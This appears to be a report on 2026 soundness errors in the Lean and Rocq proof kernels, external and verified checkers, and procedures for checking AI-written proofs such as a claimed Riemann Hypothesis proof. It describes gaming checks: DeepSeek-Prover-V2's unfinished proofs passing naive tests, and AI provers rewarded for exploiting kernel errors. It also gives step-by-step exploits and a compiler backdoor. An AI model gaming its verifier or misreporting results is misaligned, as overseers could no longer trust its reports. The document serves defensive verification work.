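After the Collatz case, the developers audited the kernel for similar mistakes. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August in the Lean Language Reference, lists twelve repairs and extra checks. These address the two July errors, three other soundness errors and one possible soundness error. Several of the remaining changes are precautions that make the kernel verify conditions it previously relied on without checking.

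One of the three new errors also affected users of comparator. The kernel could fail to detect that a complicated expression for a universe level amounted to `Prop`, the universe of statements. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as identical, even if one proof that an even number exists uses 2 as its example and another uses 4. If a function could extract the example from a proof, it would return both 2 and 4 for the same input, and 2 = 4 would follow. The kernel therefore has to identify which types are statements to block such functions.

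During the review of the Collatz repair, a contributor pointed out a related kind of declaration that the repair did not cover. Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* notes that this declaration is not known to lead to a proof of `False`, so the test allows a checker to accept or reject it. Lean 4.34.0 now rejects such declarations anyway.

That version, released on 14 September, removed three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models to attack Lean.

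One of the routes made a known, harmless weakness dangerous. The kernel can confirm that *A* equals *B* and that *B* equals *C*, yet fail to confirm that *A* equals *C*. To save time, the kernel stored equalities it had already found and joined them into groups, so if it had already compared *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, it would accept that *A* equals *C*. Its answer therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons, and a carefully built input could get two incompatible answers in one check. The repaired kernel stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

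Another route to a false proof also involved `Prop`. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a statement, it treated it as not being one instead of rejecting the declaration, and so skipped the rule against extracting data from proofs. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* records a variant from Selsam that extracts the data by a different method, which the existing safeguard did not cover. Making the kernel reject unclear cases blocks both versions.

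The remaining route was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for the kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion possible values, so enough references could make it wrap around. Lean could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to prove `False` on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

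The Lean Language Reference adds that all three attacks need deliberately constructed input. The same release stopped supporting versions of the arithmetic library GMP before 6.3.0, because bugs in them could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

A false proof can also look convincing without any error in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up text, which the security company found while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. The company stressed that the bug was not a soundness error in the kernel. Lean 4.34.0 prevents the function from using memory that Lean has already freed and removes a difference between the function's formal definition and its compiled behavior.

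People have continued to find errors in Rocq as well. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another guard-checker error. When the advisory appeared, a fix existed but was not yet part of Rocq. The demonstration derives a contradiction using two axioms that follow from univalence. These axioms are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the guard checker. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) tracks a flaw in universe checking, reported on 24 August. The Rocq 9.3.0 packages for Fedora Linux contain the fix.

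### How many errors remain

Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's release notes listed eight definite soundness errors, though one was in the module system and one in the runtime. Stérin's search in March had found none in the official kernel, but it missed at least one, because the Collatz error affected every version of Lean 4 before the repair. Whether a search finds errors therefore depends on how good the search is, as well as on whether the kernel has any.

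The overlap between the searches of 2026 can't be used to estimate the total number of errors. When two independent searches examine the same program, their overlap gives a rough estimate. If each finds ten errors and five are the same, each seems to have found about half of the errors, which suggests a total of around 20. But in 2026 developers repaired most errors before the next search began, so later searchers could not find them again, and the searchers used different models and hints. The only known overlap is the nanoda error that Chen reported and Kumar's proof exploited, and Kumar's model may have learned of it from Chen.

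In both systems, the errors cluster in the features that make a kernel large: universe levels, inductive types, recursive functions, and shortcuts for speed. These are sensible places to look for more. A kernel without such features, like HOL Light's, cannot have these errors, although it can have others.

New code can add errors even as repairs remove others. The guard-checker error with functions that call one another entered Rocq only in version 8.20, decades after the guard checker's first version. A long list of repairs probably means both that a kernel is improving and that people are examining it more closely. For a kernel as complex as Lean's or Rocq's, a 1% estimate for the chance of an exploitable error now looks far too low. Anyone who checks proofs from a capable attacker should assume that at least one such error remains.

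The risk for an honest proof is much smaller. Someone writing one would have to trigger a checker error unknowingly, the error would have to fill a gap in the argument, and the writer would have to overlook the strange construction that triggered it. Most of the errors found in 2026 require input that nobody would write by accident.

An AI prover rewarded for each accepted proof falls somewhere in between, because training would reinforce a false proof it found by chance. Its chance of finding one depends partly on what it is allowed to write. A prover limited to a fixed list of ordinary tactics could not have exploited the Collatz error, which required a program that called the kernel directly. Exploiting Rocq's error with functions that call one another required only function definitions, which a prover for verified software would have to write anyway.

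## Independent and formally verified checkers

A kernel as large as Lean's probably still contains exploitable errors, so people who check proofs from strangers have reason not to rely on one program. They can recheck each proof with an independently written program, or use a checker that has been proved to follow the rules of its logic. Lean's manual recommends external checkers for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI.

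### Nanoda and the Lean Kernel Arena

An external checker for Lean reads a text file rather than Lean source code. A separate tool writes this file, which contains every definition, theorem and proof term that a result depends on. These files are long. The one for `Nat.add_succ`, a fact about addition whose source fits on two lines, has 572 lines.

Chris Bailey's nanoda only reads an export and checks types; it has no elaborator or tactics. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a Lean forum thread about a new test site for such programs, a participant asked why nanoda checked Mathlib almost twice as fast as Lean's own kernel. Bailey replied that nanoda can use simpler data structures and memory management because it only has to do this one thing. He also suspected that identifying temporary variables by their depth in the expression, instead of by a unique name, helps it reuse earlier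 results.

The test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs every checker on the same exported proofs. It started in January 2026 and had five checkers in February. By late November it listed 36, in 14 languages that include COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The tests consist of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which either verdict is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and the site counts crashes and timeouts as declined too. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. Here is a selection:

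| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs accepted / rejected / declined | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 min |
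| con-leche | Lean | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 9.6 min |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 89 / 5 / 3 | 146 / 1 / 3 | Not completed |

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proof, and 11 of those gave the expected verdict on all 247 tests that specify one. The tests are only a sample, and many of the invalid proofs exploit errors that people had already found and repaired, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

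### One invalid proof in detail

The test `rec-missing-ih` is a proof of `False` that the official kernel accepted in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains how the proof exploits the stored equalities that OpenAI's models attacked in the summer.

When a user defines an inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor for it, which is the type's induction principle in the form of a function. For natural numbers, the recursor needs a proof for zero and a step that turns a number *n* and a proof for *n* (the induction hypothesis) into a proof for *n* + 1. The kernel goes through the type's definition once to determine which arguments the step must take, and again to write the rule for calculating with the recursor. If the two passes differ on which parts of the definition need an induction hypothesis, the recursor is broken.

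The test makes them disagree:

1. It defines three functions, A, B and C, for which an affected kernel accepts that A equals C only by combining its stored equalities of A with B and B with C.
2. The affected kernels consulted their stored equalities only when the two terms they were comparing had the same hash, a number calculated from a term to speed up comparisons. The test's author chose the terms so that the hashes matched in the first pass but not in the second, in which the kernel gives its temporary variables other names.
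3. One part of the type simplifies to the type itself only if A equals C. The first pass therefore asks for an induction hypothesis, and the second leaves it out.
4. The step now expects four arguments, but the rule supplies three, so the next argument slips into the empty place. As a result, a certain statement simplifies to `Bool`. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so `true` equals `false`.

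Rerunning an affected kernel on the exported file would not have caught the problem, because the kernel derived the same broken recursor each time. Nanoda and lean4lean both rejected the file. Rpylean, an unfinished Python checker, accepted it at first but no longer did by late November.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes another proof of `False` from the same defect. Other checkers stop this proof, some by rejecting the type it defines and others by accepting the type but not allowing data to be read out of what they recognise as a proof. Their developers did not have to foresee the attack, because it depends on a peculiarity of one program and the others were built differently.

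### How much a second checker helps

According to Hindustan Times, a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Suppose each of two checkers has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable error. If the errors are independent, the chance that both contain one is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that a tenth of this risk comes from causes that affect both checkers, such as a misleading passage in the documentation. With a probability of 0.1%, both then have the error at once. Each also has about a 0.9% chance of an error of its own, which adds roughly 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times as high as before. The same calculation for three checkers, and for checkers that are each as likely as not to contain an error, gives:

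| Number of checkers | 1% each, independent | 1% each, a tenth shared | 50% each, independent | 50% each, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 13% | 15% |

Adding a third checker barely helps when the checkers are good, because almost all the remaining risk is shared by all of them. If the checkers are poor, this shared risk matters little, but the overall risk is still high.

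John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. Some of the programmers had made different mistakes about the same difficult geometry. Inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for others, so programs written separately still tend to fail on the same inputs.

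We can learn little about proof checkers from the exact ratio, but the Arena's results have the same pattern. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, making 29 such mistakes in total. If those were spread at random over 97 tests, even three on the same test would be surprising. Six of the nine accepted the same proof, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. The six include two variants of one program and two of another, so they represent four separate projects, in several languages.

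Lean's checkers could share errors for several reasons. Breitner noted that they have no clear specification and that their authors had little to go on apart from the official kernel's behavior. In January, nanoda accepted theorems whose type was not a statement. This could not lead to a proof of `False`, but the official kernel rejected such theorems, so Bailey changed nanoda to match. Matching the official kernel makes verdicts easier to compare, but it also copies any mistake in the kernel's design.

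Checker authors also reuse each other's code, which is why lean4lean shared the official kernel's gap in July. Several of the 36 entries are plainly versions of one program, such as kefir and kefir-wasm. By contrast, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes kiota as a kernel built from scratch, "Not a nanoda fork", which recalculates some information about recursors instead of copying it from the export.

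An attacker can get a false proof past two checkers that have no error in common. The Collatz "disproof" got past Lean's kernel and nanoda by exploiting an unrelated error in each. An honest author would have had to trigger both errors by accident, on the same line, but someone who knows both can look for a proof that triggers them together.

Some pairs of errors can't be combined in this way. If one checker handles universe levels incorrectly and another handles text incorrectly, a proof that exploits the first error will normally fail in the second checker. Putting two false proofs in one file doesn't work either, because each checker rejects the proof aimed at the other. A second checker therefore removes some attacks and makes the rest harder to find. How much harder depends on how good the search is. In 2026, searches found several errors in one kernel within weeks.

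### What a verified checker proves

Fichte and Szeider's small certificate checker is verified by a Lean proof that every count it confirms is correct. *PBLean* (2026) describes another verified checker, for certificates about pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are conditions such as "at least two of these three are true". Users can run it as compiled code, which handles certificates with thousands of steps. Those who don't want to trust Lean's compiler can use a slower method that turns each certificate into a proof term for the kernel, using 15 lemmas about the individual steps. Hellwig's proof of the Morgan–Mullen conjecture runs 25 verified checkers as compiled code.

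Verifying a whole proof assistant means proving both that its checker follows the rules of its logic and that those rules are sound.

**Lean4Lean.** Carneiro's project includes a working checker and a formal definition of Lean's rules, so that he can prove theorems connecting them. The checker was the first complete one for Lean 4 apart from the official kernel. In November it accepted all 175,187 modules of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). By 2024 Carneiro had proved parts of the checker correct, and the work had already exposed a soundness error. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the abstract of a January talk at POPL, states that nobody has formalised the soundness proof for Lean's rules and that researchers do not yet completely understand how the rules behave. The unfinished verification missed Lean4Lean's gap in July. The faulty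 code broke Lean's rules, so nobody could have completed a proof that it follows them.

**MetaRocq.** In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published a type checker for Rocq's core language, with a proof in Rocq that it follows a formal specification of the rules. The group later proved that the checker also accepts everything this specification allows. The proof assumes that every calculation with a well-typed term ends. It also takes certain properties of the guard checker as given, so it doesn't cover the guard-checker errors that Claude and others found in 2026. The 2020 version left out Rocq's modules and one of its mechanisms for universe levels. Sozeau and colleagues describe their result as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base, meaning that users still have to trust the rules but no longer have to trust this program.

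**Milawa**, Jared Davis's prover from 2009, starts with a small checker for a simple logic of recursive functions. A user can replace the current checker with a more powerful one after using it to verify a proof that the new checker accepts only statements provable under the original rules. Davis repeated this until he had a checker that accepts high-level steps, such as whole simplifications. Magnus Myreen and Davis later built a Lisp system of 7,500 lines of machine code to run Milawa. Using the proof assistant HOL4, they proved that the logic is sound, that Milawa follows it and that the machine code runs Milawa correctly. Their proof covers more layers than any of the Lean or Rocq work, but few people use Milawa's logic.

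Candle is a verified version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and two colleagues published in 2022. It runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has a correctness proof. Their theorem, also proved in HOL4, states that every theorem the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. This holds whatever programs users write, because CakeML has no equivalent of OCaml's `Obj.magic`, which bypasses the type system. The proof relies on a model of the processor and on an assumption about set theory. HOL Light's simple types and small kernel made this feasible, and nobody has yet published a comparable result for all of Lean or Rocq.

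### The claim about con-leche and con-ron

Two of the newer Lean checkers, nanoda and con-leche, may come closer. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that both come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the public log kept by MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland lists both among the programs that accepted the full export of the Riemann Hypothesis proof.

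This claim is wrong as a general statement about nanoda. A version from July accepted the Collatz "disproof", and nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs behind Lean's September repairs. The claim is more plausible for con-leche, but ENTER.CO doesn't state the theorem or its assumptions. Anyone relying on the claim needs to know which definition of Lean's rules the theorem uses, which axioms it depends on, and whether it covers the program that actually runs.

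The Arena's results are consistent with the claim. Con-leche accepted no invalid proof and declined three, but declining what it can't handle doesn't make a checker unsound. Con-ron, written in Rust, and con-agua, written in assembly language, have the same scores as con-leche. The matching scores and similar names suggest that the three are related. If they are, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between con-leche and nanoda. A theorem about con-leche's Lean code would apply to con-ron only with a further proof that the Rust program does the same thing.

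The Arena's valid tests include a 669 MB export named con-leche, presumably the Lean development behind the checker of the same name. The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche all accept it. If the file contains con-leche's correctness proof, acceptance by the other three checkers is evidence that the proof is valid. Con-leche's own acceptance adds little, since a checker that accepted everything would accept that file too.

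### Why a checker cannot vouch for its own logic

Suppose somebody proved in Lean that a checker for Lean accepts only true statements. Since `False` is not true, Lean would also prove that the checker never accepts a proof of `False`. If the checker provably accepts everything that Lean's logic proves, then Lean proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent.

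MetaRocq avoids this problem by proving that its checker follows the rules, not that the rules are sound. Milawa avoids it by using HOL4, whose logic is much stronger than Milawa's, for its soundness proof.

Candle could not use that method, because HOL4 and HOL Light have essentially the same logic. Its theorem therefore assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove. John Harrison met the same obstacle in 2006, when he formalised HOL Light's logic in HOL Light. He proved that the logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent, but to prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom for a larger universe.

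A checker can also accept only part of the logic. Set theory with *n* + 1 inaccessible cardinals proves that set theory with *n* of them is consistent. Lean's logic can therefore prove, without a new axiom, that its rules are consistent under any fixed limit on the number of universes. A checker that rejects proofs above the limit could in principle be proved, unconditionally, never to accept a proof of `False`. Ordinary mathematics uses few universes, so the limit would hardly matter in practice.

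Even such a theorem is no evidence against a flaw in the logic, because it could also be proved in an inconsistent logic. ENTER.CO is therefore wrong to say that the guarantee rules out exploiting a defect in Lean's logic. If the logic is sound, such a proof can rule out programming errors. This is still valuable, since nearly all the errors found in 2026 were programming errors.

### The compiler and the runtime

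Verified source code still runs on software that may be unverified. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A Claude agent ran the library on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, where a function that reserves space for arrays could let a program write beyond that space. This error was in every version of Lean up to then. The agent could also make the library's archive reader fail, but nobody had verified that part.

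An error like this doesn't necessarily let anyone prove `False`, although the reference counter overflow repaired in September did. Lean4lean and con-leche are written in Lean and depend on the same runtime as the official kernel, so a runtime fault can affect all three. Nanoda, an unverified Rust program, doesn't use that runtime, so it may add more protection against this kind of error than a verified checker written in Lean.

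A compiler can also undermine a checker deliberately. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. His example was the program that checks passwords, but the attack would work in the same way on a proof checker:

1. The attacker adds code to a compiler that recognises the checker's source and translates it into a program that also accepts one particular false proof.
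2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions whenever somebody compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles the altered compiler, installs it and deletes the additions from the source.

From then on, the source of both the checker and the compiler is clean, so an auditor who reads every line won't find the attack. Each new version of the compiler inherits it from the version that compiled it. Lean's compiler has been written in Lean since 2025, so the attack is possible in principle. There is no public sign that anyone has tried it on a proof assistant.

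David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to test for such attacks. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, and any difference needs an explanation. The test requires a second compiler for the language, which Lean doesn't have.

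Using checkers written in several languages gives some of the same protection, because an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler involved. But compilers for different languages can share code. The standard Rust compiler and Clang, a widely used C++ compiler, both use LLVM to generate machine code.

CakeML's developers ran their compiler on its own source inside HOL4, with a proof justifying each step. They therefore did not have to rely on another compiler for the translation, and their theorem is about the resulting machine code. An attacker would have to corrupt HOL4 or the software it runs on and still produce a convincing proof.

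### Hardware faults

The machine code runs on a processor that may not do what its manual specifies. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was calculating sums over twin primes when he noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The cause was a few missing entries in a table on the chip. Every Pentium of that design had the same fault, so repeating the calculation on another one would have given the same wrong answer.

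Memory faults are usually random. Electrical disturbances or radiation can flip a bit, which in a proof checker will most likely cause a crash or the rejection of a valid proof. For the checker to accept an invalid proof, the flip would have to occur during the check of a false step and change exactly the right value. Rerunning the check on another machine makes the chance of such an error negligible.

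An attacker can raise the chance that a memory error defeats type checking. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel, who also worked on the small checker for proof-carrying code, wrote a Java program that filled memory with data arranged so that a single flipped bit in it let the program take control of the Java virtual machine about 70% of the time. They produced the flips by heating the memory with a lamp. They warned that the technique could work against any system that relies on type checking to contain untrusted programs, including proof-carrying code.

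LCF-style provers rely on type checking in this way when they run a stranger's proof script. An external checker that only reads a data file gives the attacker much less control, because none of the attacker's code runs alongside it. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits. Running different checkers on different processor designs protects against design faults like the Pentium's, which repeated runs on identical machines would not reveal.

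## Checking a proof from an untrusted author

A Lean file can run its author's code while Lean processes it, so "it compiles without errors" is a much weaker claim than "the kernel accepts this theorem". The code might bypass the kernel, or the kernel might accept a different theorem from the one the reader has in mind.

### What a clean build can hide

Limperg's *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (2023), a thread on the Lean forum, opens with a demonstration that bypasses Lean's kernel. Lean records the definitions and theorems it has accepted in its environment, and a new theorem normally enters through the kernel. Limperg's code wrote a "theorem" stating `False` directly into the environment. Later proofs could cite it because Lean treats everything there as already checked by the kernel. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran `#print axioms` on a result that relied on it, and Lean reported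 no axioms.

Mario Carneiro did not consider this a soundness error because the kernel never checked the false proof. He had known about the problem for some time and thought it was more or less inherent in the design of Lean 4. In Lean 3, the environment was a closed object that users could change only through approved functions, much like the protected theorems of LCF. Lean 4 lets users construct an environment with any contents, and even redefine the `#print axioms` command. Eric Wieser added that honest authors could run into the same problem, because a badly written tool that generates theorems might fail to send them to the kernel.

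An author can also leave a `sorry` somewhere in a long development, add an axiom, or change what the statement means, for example by redefining `+`. Buzzard argued that people can easily check a short statement by eye, even if a million lines of proof follow. Wieser replied that the redefinition might be hidden among those lines.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny files with Lean 4.34.1. Five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one appeared to prove that 1 is prime, and one was a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4. All seven built successfully. The list of axioms exposed two of the six bad files, and rechecking the compiled results with the kernel exposed a third. The other three had altered definitions or types. They passed every kernel, including nanoda, and the problem was visible only to someone who read the statement and its definitions. The author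 is pseudonymous, but the results agree with how Lean works.

Each check therefore catches a different fault:

| Fault | Clean build | List of axioms | Kernel replay | Comparison with a trusted statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder or extra axiom | Passes | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| Theorem that bypassed the kernel | Passes | Passes | Caught | Passes |
| Changed statement or definition | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
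| Proof that exploits a kernel error | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless another checker rejects it | Passes |

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unfinished proofs

A prover can benefit from such a gap without anyone planning it. In April 2025 the company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which, like AlphaProof, had learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs. The large version had 671 billion parameters and the small one had 7 billion. DeepSeek reported that the small model had solved 13 problems that the large one had not, all from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Many of the small model's proofs used facts about infinite cardinal numbers in an unusual way, which DeepSeek presented as a skill the model had discovered in training.

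Lean users found that some of these proofs were unfinished. The unfinished proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that might help. It is meant for interactive use and leaves a placeholder if it can't complete a step. Lean should then have reported a problem, but a bug in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, could suppress the message. An automatic test that only checked for error messages, or for the word `sorry` in the text, would therefore count the proof as complete.

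The kernel was not at fault. The proof terms contained the axiom `sorryAx`, and an axiom audit would have found it.

Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. The DeepSeek case is compatible with this, since the model did not attack the kernel and there is no reason to think it intended to cheat. Unfinished proofs could earn a reward in training, so it is sensible to check every AI-written proof as if it came from a dishonest author, even if nobody suspects the AI or its developers of dishonesty.

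### lean4checker, SafeVerify and comparator

Lean's developers responded to Limperg's demonstration within hours. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, announced plans for a small program to recheck compiled files, then a reader for exported proofs, and in the long term a version of nanoda for Lean 4. Kim Morrison had a prototype of the first program by the next morning. It detected Limperg's trick and another in which a false theorem cited itself as its proof.

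This program became lean4checker, and recent versions of Lean include it as `leanchecker`. It loads the files that Lean writes when it compiles a proof and sends each declaration through the kernel again, without running the author's tactics. This catches theorems that bypassed the kernel. But lean4checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the author was supposed to prove, and it accepts extra axioms. The compiled files are also images of Lean's memory, and an attacker might be able to construct one that interferes with the program loading it.

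**SafeVerify**, by a developer who uses the name GasStationManager, adds a comparison between the compiled submission and a compiled reference file that contains the required statements. It checks that the submission proves those statements unchanged, uses only the standard axioms, and passes the kernel's check on replay. Someone still has to isolate the build, and SafeVerify, like lean4checker, loads the submission's compiled file.

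**Comparator**, from Lean's developers, adds the isolation. It builds the submission in a sandbox and then works with a text export of the result instead of the compiled files. It can also pass this export to several kernels.

Comparator was still new in December 2025, when people on the Lean forum discussed adversarial proofs in Colboubrani's thread. One participant wanted others to test it rigorously so that it would be ready when somebody needed it. Another, Violeta Hernández, recalled that when someone had earlier proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, forum members immediately thought of many ways to cheat it.

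### The procedure

The full procedure has six steps:

1. **Write a challenge file.** Somebody other than the prover writes the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The file imports only trusted libraries such as Mathlib.
2. **Build the submission in a sandbox.** The sandbox keeps the author's code away from the challenge, the checkers and the rest of the computer. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so other people can compile the same code.
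3. **Export both files.** The export uses the text format that external checkers read.
4. **Compare the statements.** A program checks that the required statement is the same in both exports, along with every definition it uses, down to the most basic ones. If the submission has altered the meaning of a plus sign in the statement, the comparison fails.
5. **Audit the axioms.** The proof may depend only on axioms that the person checking it has approved in advance.
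6. **Recheck the export with several kernels.**

A checker can read the export without running any of the author's code. The export also doesn't have to be a faithful copy of the submission. Even if hostile code tampers with it during the build, the theorem is true as long as the resulting file contains a valid proof of the challenge. If the file doesn't contain one, one of the last three steps will reject it, unless the kernels share an error. So nobody has to trust the submission's build or the export tool.

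If hostile code could alter the challenge or one of the checkers, it could make the procedure confirm the wrong theorem. So the submission has to run in a sandbox, and the challenge has to come from files that the prover never controlled.

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge's release of 20 November consisted of a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files, with 17,374,215 lines according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. There was no ordinary proof to compare the Lean archive with. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said a full written version would be unreadable and mentioned a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages.

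Buzzard had published advice for such cases eight days earlier in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post sets out four questions about AI-written Lean code. According to Xataka, they are whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

The second question can be hard to answer in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

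For the Riemann Hypothesis, the first question had an unusually good answer. Mathlib already contained a formal statement, from the project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. Alpöge therefore didn't have to write the statement he was proving. Mathlib's definition says that a complex number *s* has real part 1/2 whenever all of the following hold:

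- the Riemann zeta function is zero at *s*;
- *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number;
- *s* is not 1.

The second condition excludes the trivial zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. The third is a technicality. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an artificial value there. The condition keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

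The archive's main file contains five theorems. One is the Riemann Hypothesis. Another is a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The theorems do not cover the wider families of functions for which the same pattern might hold (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026).

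### The first day of checks

Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran the most extensively documented checks. His results as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release appear in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling everything with Lean 4.33.1 | 16:43 | No errors |
| Replay of the compiled files with `leanchecker` | About 18:17 | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
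| Nanoda on the export | 19:05 | Accepted, after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Con-leche on the export | 21:19 | Accepted, after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Comparison of statements with con-leche | 21:19 | All five theorems matched the challenge |
| Lean4lean on the compiled files | About 21:55 | Accepted all modules, five of them after a rerun |
| Lean's own kernel on the export | Still running | No verdict yet |
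| Comparator from start to finish | Still running | Statements and axioms had passed in one run |

The environment contains 15 axioms, all of which came with Lean itself, and the five theorems use only the three standard ones. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so Mathlib had not been altered.

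The exported proof takes up 61.6 GB. The export of the challenge is only about 350 MB, but it contains 51,692 declarations because the definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function depend on many others. To repeat the check, a reader can download both files, confirm that they match Sutherland's published hashes (short fingerprints calculated from their contents), and run the checkers without compiling anything. The check needs about 100 GB of memory.

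Some runs failed at first, but no checker reported an invalid step. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps in a calculation, and all five passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types, but a newer version of con-leche did. The copy of lean4lean that came with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't read files from Lean 4.33.

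The replay with `leanchecker` is weaker evidence than it looks. Compiled files generally work only with the version of Lean that produced them, so the replay presumably used the kernel of version 4.33.1. That kernel probably still had the errors that were repaired in September with version 4.34.0, and a proof that exploited one of them could have passed. A text export doesn't have this limitation, because newer checkers can read it too. Sutherland built con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, and nanoda doesn't use Lean's kernel or its runtime.

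### Other checks and the joint statement

Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo separately checked the proof, starting from Alpöge's archive. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all modules compiled, that the theorems use only the three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted everything. He also scanned the source files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption. Nanoda counted 1,484,729 declarations, whereas con-leche had counted 1,468,418 in Sutherland's run, presumably because the two programs count differently. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers also ran Tenet, a checker written in C#, and a Java version of it, and both accepted the proof.

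Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so an Anthropic product helped run the checks on a proof that Claude had helped find. This doesn't affect what nanoda or con-leche accept, but a faulty or dishonest agent could run the wrong file or misreport a result. The best protection is for other people to repeat the checks, and Sutherland and Rubinstein published what is needed to do so.

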